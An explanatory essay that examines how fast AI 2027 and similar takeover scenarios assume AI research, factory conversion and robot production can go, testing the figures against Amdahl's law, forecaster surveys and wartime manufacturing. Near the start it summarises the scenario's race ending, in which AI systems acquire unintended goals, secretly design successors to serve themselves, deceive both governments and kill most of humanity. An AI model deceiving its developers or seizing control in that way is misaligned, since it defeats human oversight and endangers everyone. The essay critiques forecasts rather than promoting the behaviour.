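# How fast each step is assumed to go in AI 2027 and similar takeover scenarios: research, robots, factories, weapons and permits

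## The scenario and the kinds of speedup it uses

An AI takeover scenario is a forecast, usually written as a dated story, of how AI systems might come to control the economy, the armed forces and the government against the wishes of the people who built them. Several appeared in 2024 and 2025, and they tend to follow the same sequence. AI systems first speed up research on AI itself. The far better systems that result then design robots, factories and weapons, which humans build. Once there are enough robots to keep everything running without human workers, the AI systems no longer need anyone's cooperation. Each step takes time, so anyone who names a year for the takeover also assumes a pace for the research, the robots, the factories and the weapons, and for the permits that such projects normally need.

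*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, attaches dates, numbers and footnotes to most of its story, which makes its assumptions about speed unusually easy to find. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project, a forecasting group, after he left OpenAI in 2024. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. The story splits into two endings in October 2027: a "slowdown" ending, in which a small group of humans keeps control of the American AI, and a "race" ending, in which nobody keeps control of it.

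### The race ending

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for the leading AI developer, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI system that can do the work of its best programmer faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The copies take over the coding in AI research. By September their successor, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, and it has acquired goals that its makers did not intend. Staff find signs of this, but in October a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By December 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

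The physical build-up comes in 2028, when the United States and China each create special economic zones where the government waives ordinary permits and rules. AI systems plan the factories and laboratories there, and human workers do much of the early construction, following instructions from smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories make a million new robots a month. In 2029 the two countries end their arms race with a deal to replace both national AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The deal is a sham, because the American and Chinese AIs have designed Consensus-1 to serve themselves. Factories and solar panels spread until the remaining humans are in the way, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

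### What the dates mean

The year in the title was the team's most likely year for superhuman AI at the time of publication, not their median, the date by which they thought the chance reached 50 percent. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still have a later median, because the remaining probability is spread over decades. Alexander explains the difference in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and the other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. The team kept the original dates partly because changing them would have meant rewriting everything that depended on them.

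Newspapers later compared the year the group had originally considered most likely with its newer medians. The project corrected this error in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

AI 2027 has AI progress within a year from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task, but calls it plausible that this could go up to about five times slower or faster. The progress shown in 2027 might then take five years, or ten weeks. The scenario describes its timing for the robots and factories of 2028 and 2029 as very uncertain and gives no comparable range. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland was asked why the AI waits until 2030 and said the team had not thought much about the exact timing.

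The AI Futures Project has since revised its views on the early part of the scenario. Its *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the original forecasting model in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had. In a 2026 update, the group judged that real progress was about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. That comparison could cover only the opening of the scenario, which includes no robot factories.

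### Four quantities that readers confuse

People arguing about whether the scenario is too fast often confuse different kinds of speedup. "30 times faster" could describe at least four quantities in the story, and a number that is reasonable for one can be absurd for another.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example from *AI 2027* | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | How fast one AI copy reads, writes and reasons, relative to a human | 30 times, in March 2027 | A calculation from the available computing power |
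| Research multiplier | How fast algorithms improve with AI, relative to humans working alone | 4 times, in March 2027 | A model that relies heavily on judgement |
| Speedup over a precedent | How fast a process runs, relative to a historical case | 5 times, for converting factories as in the Second World War | A guess in a footnote |
| Doubling time | How long an industry or a stock of robots takes to double | About a year, for a self-sufficient robot economy | Loose comparisons with car factories and living things |

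Thinking speed is how fast a single copy of the AI thinks compared with a human. It depends on the chips and partly on the operator's choice, since the same hardware can run many copies slowly or fewer copies quickly. By mid-2028 in the story, the average is about 200 times human speed. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that this is why the Agent-5 collective can experience a century in six months (200 times half a year is 100 years). The collective can spend that century reading, arguing and planning, but the factories outside still have only six months to operate.

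The research multiplier is what AI 2027 calls the "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 4 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in four weeks without it. This accounts for the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, but covers only algorithmic progress. Better algorithms have supplied only about half of past AI progress and more computing power the other half, so AI 2027 counts a fourfold speedup in algorithmic progress as roughly a doubling of the overall pace.

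A multiplier also specifies how fast progress goes but not how far it can go. In the authors' example, the cost of training a model of GPT-4's class halves every year under ordinary research, and then the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost would now halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the researchers hit diminishing returns and physical limits. Five to ten years of discoveries would arrive within 18 to 37 days, and then the discoveries would stop.

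Thinking speed and the research multiplier are different quantities that are easily confused. In March 2027, the thinking speed is 30 times a person's and the research multiplier is 4. By September both are about 50, but the match is a coincidence. OpenBrain gets its multiplier of 50 from 300,000 copies of a better-than-human AI researcher, each thinking 50 times faster than a person, which all compete for a limited supply of chips to run experiments. The number 30 also has a second use in the supporting documents. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as one that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best programmer, and adds that it need not think 30 times faster to do so.

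A speedup over a precedent is applied to the time a historical case took. AI 2027 imagines car factories switching to robots about five times faster than factories switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. If a wartime conversion took two years, the robot version would take a little under five months. Any error in the wartime figure, or in the assumption that the two conversions are similar, carries over to the estimate.

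Unlike the other figures, doubling time is measured in units of time, and a smaller value means faster growth. Its effects also compound. A factory conversion that runs five times faster saves time once, whereas an industry that doubles every year is eight times larger after three years and about a thousand times larger after ten. Dividing one doubling time by another gives a multiple that can be compared with the other figures. The world economy's present doubling time is estimated at around twenty years, so a one-year doubling time means growth about twenty times faster.

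Of the speedups, only the research multiplier came from a model. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it at successive levels of AI capability, then simulated how quickly research would move from one level to the next. The figure for thinking speed came from a hardware calculation, and it describes how fast the AIs think, which doesn't determine how fast they get work done. A separate model, in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, produced the arrival date of automated coding. AI 2027 covers factories and robots in a text box and some footnotes.

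Even for research, which was modelled, the story's dates did not come straight from a simulation. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but that the timelines and takeoff documents served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The simulation's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months after the date in the story, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

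### Amdahl's formula and the compressible share

A high thinking speed can go with a low speedup because most jobs contain some waiting. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the point in 1967 about programs that run on several processors at once, and the arithmetic carries over to any project. Call the compressible share *p*: the fraction of a project's original duration that faster or better thinking could remove. Suppose that this part runs *s* times faster and the rest runs as before. The compressible part now takes *p/s* of the original duration, the rest still takes 1 − *p*, and the speedup of the whole project is

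S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows without limit, *p/s* shrinks to nothing and S approaches 1/(1 − *p*). No amount of thinking speed gets past that ceiling.

If a project lasts 10 months, with 8 spent thinking and 2 spent waiting for a test to finish, *p* is 0.8.

| Speed gain on thinking (s) | Thinking, months | Waiting, months | Total, months | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
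| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 2 | 2.27 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 2 | 2.04 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

However fast the thinking gets, the project can never run more than 5 times faster. In the story, the AI's thinking speed rises from 30 times to 200 times between March 2027 and mid-2028, which saves the project about a week.

Once *s* is large, the overall speedup depends mostly on *p*. With thinking 30 times faster, a project that is half thinking runs about 1.9 times faster, and one that is 95 percent thinking runs about 12 times faster. The same AI could therefore transform software within months and barely speed up construction. Two people who agree about how capable and fast the AI will be can still disagree by a factor of six about how much it gets done, if they assume different values of *p*.

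The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the *p* that a claimed speedup implies. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder makes the coding in AI research about 100 times faster and the research as a whole about 5 times faster, which implies a *p* of 0.81. They made a best guess at several separate gains rather than starting from a value of *p*. If faster coding could remove only half of the time in AI research, the speedup would be 2. If better direction is the only thing that changes, the fivefold figure for factory conversion implies a *p* of at least 0.8, meaning that a good enough manager could have saved at least four fifths of the time the wartime conversions took.

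### Why the share is not fixed

The value of *p* depends on how the work is done, so a ceiling calculated from how people work today may not hold later. Suppose the two months of waiting in the example are two one-month tests, and the second is needed only because the first design failed. A better designer who gets it right the first time removes one month of waiting, which raises the ceiling on the speedup from 5 to 10. Or suppose that neither test depends on the result of the other. Someone with a second test rig can then run both in the same month, which also raises the ceiling to 10.

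AI research offers a real example of the first kind. Lifland told AXRP that in the group's newer model, unlimited coding labour speeds up research by at most about 15 times, because the chips that run the experiments and the skill of the people choosing them stay the same. Better "research taste", meaning skill in choosing experiments and interpreting the results, gets more out of the same chips. A researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much from them, because fewer experiments are wasted, even though each one takes as long as before. Lifland expects taste to reach a limit eventually too. Still, a critic who treats all the hours that experiments take today as incompressible will set the ceiling too low.

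Faster thinking can also lengthen the wait for tests. If ten teams can finish their designs in the time one used to need, they all need the same test rig at once and the queue grows. If the wait grows from two months to four, even instantaneous thinking makes the ten-month project only 2.5 times faster. OpenBrain's 300,000 AI researchers face the same problem with chips.

Some measurements require a fixed wait. Finding out how many patients on a cancer drug are alive after five years takes five years. Running a thousand trials in parallel would yield far more data than running one, and good judgement might pick a better drug to begin with, but neither would shorten that wait.

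## AI research: the one speedup that was modelled

In AI 2027, the research multiplier rises slowly for a year and then very fast. OpenBrain's Agent-1 gives a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, the latest Agent-1 could double the pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor, Agent-2, triples it. Agent-3, the superhuman coder, brings the multiplier to 4 in March. It then reaches 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September, when Agent-4 takes over the research. At that pace, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

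AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the later part, because the forecast to that point extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI in the scenario speeds up the research that improves it, and the numbers rely on the *Takeoff Forecast*.

### From human years to calendar months

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide progress from the superhuman coder to superintelligence into three steps. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without help from AI or extra computing power, and what the research multiplier would be at the start and end of the step. A simulation then converts the human years into calendar time.

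| Milestone | Research multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Simulated median time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

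A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is as fast and as numerous, but far more skilled. It is twice as many doublings of skill above the best human as that human is above the company's median researcher.

Dividing the human years by the multiplier is almost all there is to the simulation. The one complication is that the multiplier keeps rising during a step. If it rises from *m₁* to *m₂* by a constant percentage for each human-year of work completed, a step that would take humans *T* years takes

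t = T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the second step, *T* is 19 and the multiplier goes from 25 to 250. The fraction is 0.0156, and multiplying it by 19 gives 0.3 years, or a little under four months, which matches the simulated median. Together, the three steps fit about 118 years of human research into roughly one year.

Nobody can observe the human-only times, so they are estimates too. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four cases. They gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the necessary research skills, and a 25 percent chance that it would need new training environments, which human engineers could build in about two years. They gave a 30 percent chance that the training would need much more computing power, and a 30 percent chance that closing the gap would require solving a scientific problem. They guessed about five years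 for either of these last two cases.

The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. If it takes 10 years of research to automate the median researcher at a leading company and 5 more to match the best one, total effort grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that skill rises by the same amount each time total effort grows by the same factor. The next gap in skill is twice as large, so total effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If matching the best researcher took 10 years rather than 5, a change no one can verify, the same arithmetic would give 60 years, about three times as long.

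They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch for estimates. The forecasters expected the second step to take about a year of calendar time, three times the simulated median. The intervals in the table are very wide, but they don't include uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation treats as known. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as a limitation, along with the omission of growth in computing power, which would shorten the steps.

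### Why 200,000 fast copies only quadruple the pace

In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. This takes about 6 percent of the company's computing power, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland in *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario. The copies match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but they only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress.

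The reason is that coding is only one step in AI research. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, codes it, trains a small model with it, and checks whether it helped. If it did, the team tries it at a larger scale. Agent-3 makes the coding almost instantaneous, but a training run still takes as long on the same chips, and in March Agent-3 is still worse than OpenBrain's best people at deciding what to try next.

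In the story, thinking is 30 times faster and the overall speedup is 4. By Amdahl's formula, the share of the original time that can be compressed, *p*, is then about 0.78. The other 22 percent limits the overall speedup to about 4.5, so even infinitely fast coders would hardly improve on Agent-3.

Kokotajlo and Lifland find most of the gain in the coders' ability to get more out of the chips. Today a company might give its most important project 20 percent of its experiment chips. Giving it all of them would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle, or do something unimportant, while the team wrote code for the next experiment. Once coding takes almost no time, the next experiment can start as soon as the last one ends, and the same project with all the chips could go about five times faster. They estimate that being able to concentrate chips this way speeds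 up research as a whole by 1.5 to 3 times.

Running smaller experiments and wasting fewer of them might each speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2. AI coders can search for bugs before a run starts and watch it overnight, when human teams often leave even medium-sized experiments unattended. More elaborate experiments could add another factor of 1.1 to 1.5. But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which might reduce the speed by up to a fifth. The combined estimate is 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as just a guess. They round it down to 5, and the story uses 4.

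### Where the 25 comes from

For the superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters tried the same method of multiplying separate gains and got a speedup of 417, which they thought was too high and gave little weight. They acknowledge that this is a reason to be wary of the speedup of 5 at the previous milestone as well, since the method may be somewhat wrong there too.

They preferred two estimates based on surveys. The first assumes that every researcher works 30 times faster on the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60 percent of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, since researchers at leading companies probably depend more on large experiments, and extrapolated to 22 percent for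 a thirtieth. (Their formula gives 26 percent, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Working 30 times faster at 22 percent effectiveness gives an overall speedup of about 7 times.

They then multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. After a deduction for lack of diversity, the result was 26, with a 90 percent interval from 8 to 139.

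The second estimate used a survey from March 2024, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. They estimated that overall progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast as it was then, with an average of about 5. Doubling that average to count only algorithmic progress, then multiplying by 2.5 for skill, gave a speedup of 24 times.

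Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods include the same factor of 2.5. That factor came from asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people.

### Beyond 25, the choice of experiments

Amdahl's formula stops being useful at about this point. Agent-4 thinks 50 times faster than a human and gives a multiplier of about 50. In the formula, the overall speedup can equal the speedup in thinking only if *p* is 1, meaning that nobody waits for an experiment, but in the story waiting for experiments is OpenBrain's main problem. The formula can't produce a multiplier of 250 at all, because the superintelligent AI researcher does its tasks only 30 times faster than the best human, and no value of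 *p* turns 30 into 250.

The numbers are consistent only if better research taste lets the AI make the same progress with fewer experiments. Without better taste, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect limited hardware to make returns diminish sharply, so every multiplier above about 25 depends on AI having better taste than any human.

Their estimate of how much better again comes from the eight friends, whose median answer was that taste alone accounts for a 3.25-fold difference between a company of median researchers and a company of the best. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, so 3.25 is squared to give about 10, and 10 times 25 is 250. The squaring makes the result very sensitive to the size of the gap. If the true difference were 2, the multiplier would be 100, and if it were 10, the multiplier would be 2,500.

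It is also an extrapolation beyond the range that anyone has observed. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend it by arguing that the benefits of skill do not seem to level off among the best human researchers, so there is little reason to think the limit lies just above them. That seems right, but it supports the claim that there is some room above the human range much more than it supports their belief that there is room for a factor of 1,000.

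Taste also has to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. The measure of this is *r*, the number of times the value of the AIs' research labour doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Each round of improvement comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, but if it is below 1, the rounds take longer and progress gradually dies away unless more chips are added.

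Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report modelled the same feedback loop, guessed 2 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argued that *r* is near or below 1 once the need for experiments and data is included, and that software efficiency would grow less than tenfold before progress slowed. On that view, OpenBrain could briefly have a very high multiplier and get little from it. Even in the story, Agent-4 is within weeks of reaching the limits of its design.

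### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, of the blog Second Thoughts, thought the high multipliers left too little room for anything to go wrong. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025), he pointed out that making a new model takes much more than designing and running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design tests, manage long training runs and check for safety problems, and different fields may need their own experts and data. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest, and the slowest part will limit the overall speedup.

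The discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* includes an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is no better than people at ten of them, each making up 0.1 percent of the work. Those ten take 1 percent of the time, so research would go only 100 times faster even if everything else became instantaneous. That limit would allow Agent-4's multiplier of 50, but not multipliers of 250 or 2,000.

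Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this argument. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in running them, and running them takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to 2, but good enough choices could exceed that, because each completed experiment would be worth more. Newman thought this worked for two factors that multiply together but not for a long list of unrelated chores, because a better choice of experiment doesn't help with, say, cleaning a dataset. He also expected AI to develop good research taste well after it could do the coding.

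Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not work on the scenario, replied to Newman that a superhuman AI researcher must by definition beat people at every part of the job that could hold the work back. An AI that was useless at ten activities would not have reached the milestone. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and, partly for that reason, withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

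The reply only partly answers the objection. If the milestones require AI to be good at everything, they are harder to reach, and Newman said he might now expect them to take longer. The slow activities still delay superintelligence, but at an earlier stage. The objection now applies to the human-only times instead of the multipliers, and the evidence for those times is at least as thin.

The definition also leaves the shortage of chips in place. A commenter compared AI research with pure mathematics, where a billion fast copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians would presumably speed up progress more than a thousandfold, since proofs don't require experiments. AI research does, and its experiments run on chips, so the disagreement is over how much more researchers with better judgement could get out of a fixed supply. The commenter thought more than a hundred times as much was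 possible.

According to Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, sceptics answer that smarter researchers may well use chips more efficiently, but that the explosion then cannot begin until AI is already smarter than human researchers. This partly matches the scenario, in which coding ability alone raises the multiplier only to 4.

Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe. In *When Decades Become Days*, published on Second Thoughts, he worked out what a multiplier of about 2,500, near the end of the story, might require. The AI could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each one, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, and reaching that multiplier would take something like all four.

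### What the evidence shows so far

The AI Futures Project's newer AI Futures Model assumes less help from AI before coding is fully automated than the original forecast did, which is a large part of why the project's forecasts moved later. In the new model, a fast takeoff usually requires research taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. Lifland put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year at 30 percent, whereas the median in the original forecast was roughly a year.

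Evidence from real companies covers only the lowest multipliers. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is consistent with the scenario, where the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and the overall pace doubles only in March 2027, with Agent-3, but it is evidence against the idea that AI research is already well ahead of the scenario.

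The finding is also an imperfect measure of the multiplier, since no leading company does the same research without AI for comparison. A company's pace can rise because it bought more chips or hired more people, and it can stay flat if harder problems offset the help from AI. Multipliers of 1.1 and 1.5 would both fit what Anthropic reported, and neither would be much evidence about whether 25 or 250 is possible.

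### Research without leaving the data centre

Despite these doubts, AI research is the easiest step in the scenario to speed up. OpenBrain already owns the chips, and the experiments, results and AIs that interpret them are all in its data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train its next model, while a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

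Even here, the assumption that everything can happen indoors may be too strong. Newman gives the example of Waymo, the self-driving car company, whose idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night in a parking lot it had rented in San Francisco. The development team seems not to have anticipated this, and the company found the problem only once many cars were in use. An AI that has to become superhuman at business or biology within months would have little time to make such discoveries.

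Robots, factories and weapons depend much more on the outside world than AI research does. OpenBrain can decide overnight to give all its chips to one experiment, but it cannot do the same with another company's assembly line, a shipment of motors or a test range. The AIs have to wait for physical work that other people control, and better research taste shortens the wait only when it makes some of that work unnecessary.

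## Converting car factories to build robots

The first big physical speedup in AI 2027 comes from existing factories. At the start of 2028, the AIs can design better robots than any on the market but have nowhere to make them. So they convert these factories, then use the first robots to help build newer factories, which make better robots.

The precedent for a fast conversion is the Second World War, when the United States and other countries switched car plants to tanks and aircraft, redirected raw materials to military products and rerouted transport. AI 2027 assumes the conversion to robots would go "about 5x faster" because it would be better managed, with superintelligences instructing the workers by phone, talking to every supplier and tracking every shipment. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project calls this figure "a reasonable guess" for a conversion run by a million superintelligences,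 with some allowance for bottlenecks, and adds, "Of course we are very uncertain."

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise starts with AI directing human workers, followed by fully autonomous robot factories. It predicts that AI-directed human labour will bring gains sooner than robots would.

Buying the factories is probably the easiest part. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain buys the ones it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Scott Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies combined, excluding Tesla.

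Alexander's own argument assumes a smaller speedup. He reasons that if 1940s bureaucrats could convert factories in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one, though he admits he is sceptical even of that. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that superintelligence could make a scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than has been possible historically. A conversion that took three years in the war would take one year at Alexander's speed, about seven months at the footnote's, and between just under four months and 18 months at Todd's.

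### The data centre built in a tenth of the time

As a modern example in support, AI 2027 cites a remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about 10 percent of the usual time. In a footnote to the slowdown ending, AI 2027 argues that the superintelligences would be as far above Musk as he is above an ordinary construction manager, and would also think faster. The AI Futures Project takes Huang's remark "with a massive grain of salt", and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

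There are two more reasons to discount Huang's remark. His company sells the chips that go into data centres, so he is not a neutral judge of his customers. The comparison also depends on what the builder started with. A builder who already has a suitable building, a power supply and priority access to chips can skip much of the normal schedule, regardless of how good the management is.

Filling a data centre also differs from converting a factory. The servers and cooling equipment come from companies that already make them, and the builder has to have them delivered, installed and connected. A favoured customer can do this quickly because other customers wait longer. The story's million robots a month would require far more motors and gears than all factories now make, so being served first wouldn't secure enough of them. Musk's data centre is decent evidence that construction schedules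 contain a lot of slack, but weak evidence about how fast a new product can reach mass production.

### Where the three years went

A fivefold speedup would cut a three-year conversion to about seven months. Those seven months would have to cover both the work that can't be sped up and everything else, which would still take some time because people have to bolt machines to the floor. If good direction made everything else ten times faster, which is generous, the work that can't be sped up could take no more than four months.

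Alexander's example of a fast wartime transition is Willow Run, the Michigan plant where Ford made B-24 bombers. Three years after the government first asked for it, the plant was producing about a bomber an hour. The Henry Ford's *Wing Assembly at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Bomber Plant, Michigan, 1942* gives the peak rate as one every 63 minutes.

But Willow Run was a new factory, so it is an odd model for a conversion. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, and workers poured the last concrete for the airport next door on 4 December. Construction took seven and a half months, slightly longer than the whole project would take at five times its actual speed. A conversion avoids most of that work, and wartime builders finished some other factories in as little as 30 days, so construction need not be the main obstacle.

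Most of the three years went into learning to make the aircraft. Before the war, American companies built planes one at a time and largely by hand, and a plane cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car, according to a history by Brian Potter excerpted in New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024). Ford wanted to build them on an assembly line, but Willow Run produced almost nothing for its first two years, and at one point the government considered taking it over.

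Better management could have prevented many of these delays. When Ford took on the B-24, it found drawings for only about 80 percent of the aircraft, and many of them contradicted one another. It turned the original 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. Many AIs working at once might do that in a day, and could also talk each worker through the job. Aircraft makers also hoarded materials, which made shortages worse, and an AI that tracked every shipment could have prevented some of the hoarding.

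The design changes are harder to classify. Flight tests of the B-29 bomber led to 900 changes before large-scale production began. Changes kept coming after that, so the industry flew finished aircraft to "modification centres", where installing a part could take hundreds of hours instead of the few minutes it took in a factory. The centres used between a quarter and half of all the labour that went into building military aircraft. Better planning would have avoided much of this waste, and better designers would have made fewer mistakes. But some faults appear only when a machine is in use, and the factory then has to change its tools as well as its drawings.

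Tools were the main physical delay. Ford needed more than 30,000 dies, the shaped blocks that press sheet metal into parts, for the B-24, which the Ann Arbor District Library compares to eight or nine changes of car model. USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II* includes an auto executive's forecast that it would take 18 months to get the tools for war production in place and another 18 to reach peak output. Five times faster would mean having the tools in under four months. An AI could design the dies almost at once, but manufacturers would still have to cut, deliver and fit them in that time.

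Nearly every American aircraft model of the war then took more than a year to go from the fifth plane built to the 500th. The bottleneck also shifted, from factories and machine tools to materials and finally to workers. A superintelligence could presumably predict each shortage and order early, which would save a lot of time. But the aluminium would still have to be produced, and American capacity for that took about three years to quadruple.

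Converting car factories to build robots may be easier than the comparison with bombers suggests. A B-25 bomber had about 165,000 parts, not counting its engines, instruments or rivets, whereas a car had about 5,000. A humanoid robot's part count is closer to a car's. Superintelligent designers could also choose parts that car plants already know how to make, so that more of the old tools would still be useful. Ford did not have that option when it began making aircraft engines at its Rouge plant, where its existing tools covered only a tenth of what it needed.

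### How much of it was conversion

The wartime aircraft programme relied less on converting existing factories than the analogy suggests. Floor space for making aircraft engines grew from 1.7 million square feet to 75 million, and the federal government paid for so many new plants that by the end of the war it owned roughly 90 percent of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity. Carmakers supplied a great deal, including about 56 percent of the engines, but the established aircraft companies kept most of the final assembly.

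According to Smithsonian Magazine, a division of General Motors built more than 5,000 Wildcat fighters and most of the Navy's Avenger torpedo bombers. Potter therefore seems to be wrong that Ford was the only company from outside the aircraft industry to deliver complete aircraft in appreciable numbers. Carmakers could learn to make whole aircraft, but much of what they contributed was staff, methods and parts, and a lot of the work took place in buildings that did not exist in 1939.

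The effort also had a head start. Britain and France began placing large orders with American companies in 1938, and by one estimate their investment in the factories brought the expansion forward by a year. Nearly every aircraft that the United States made in large numbers was already in design by June 1940. Even the B-24, one of the less mature designs, gave Ford a working aircraft to copy. Its designer, Consolidated, had completed only seven and delivered three when the Army decided to mass-produce it, according to Quigley's history of Willow Run.

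### What factories can do now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives a more recent baseline than the war. Denain and Rivière found that fully retooling an American car assembly plant can take 6 to 10 months. Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville switched from petrol cars to electric ones in 8 to 10 months. In China, Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months, although a new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more.

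Human managers did all of this, which makes the fivefold figure look much less extreme. A conversion five times faster than a three-year wartime one would take about seven months, which is how long an ordinary retool can take now. One five times faster than a modern retool would take five to nine weeks. The footnote refers to the wartime conversions, so it most naturally implies seven months, which is fairly believable for a single plant.

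But the Louisville plant made cars both before and after the retool. Its managers knew what they were going to build, and the car industry already had suppliers for most of the parts. The 6 to 10 months don't include the time to invent a new product or build up an industry to supply it, both of which are necessary in AI 2027.

### A million robots a month

At the end of 2028, factories in AI 2027 are making robots at a rate of 12 million a year. Factories around the world installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms and only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The scenario's rate is about 21 times their figure for arms and 750 times their figure for humanoids.

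Other kinds of robot are already far more common than humanoids. Manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, or nearly three million a month, and most were vacuum cleaners. AI 2027 doesn't say that its million robots are humanoids, and a note to the slowdown ending describes many of the new robots there as immobile and closer to machine tools. That makes the target easier to meet than if they all had to be humanoids, but vacuum cleaners aren't a fair comparison because these robots have to build factories.

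Few humanoid robots are made, mostly because demand is low. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics expected to ship "hundreds" of its robots in 2025 from a factory that can make over 10,000 a year. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months. If that continued, all companies together would make about 64,000 in 2026, but Denain and Rivière think the trend is probably anomalous, because it starts from so few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

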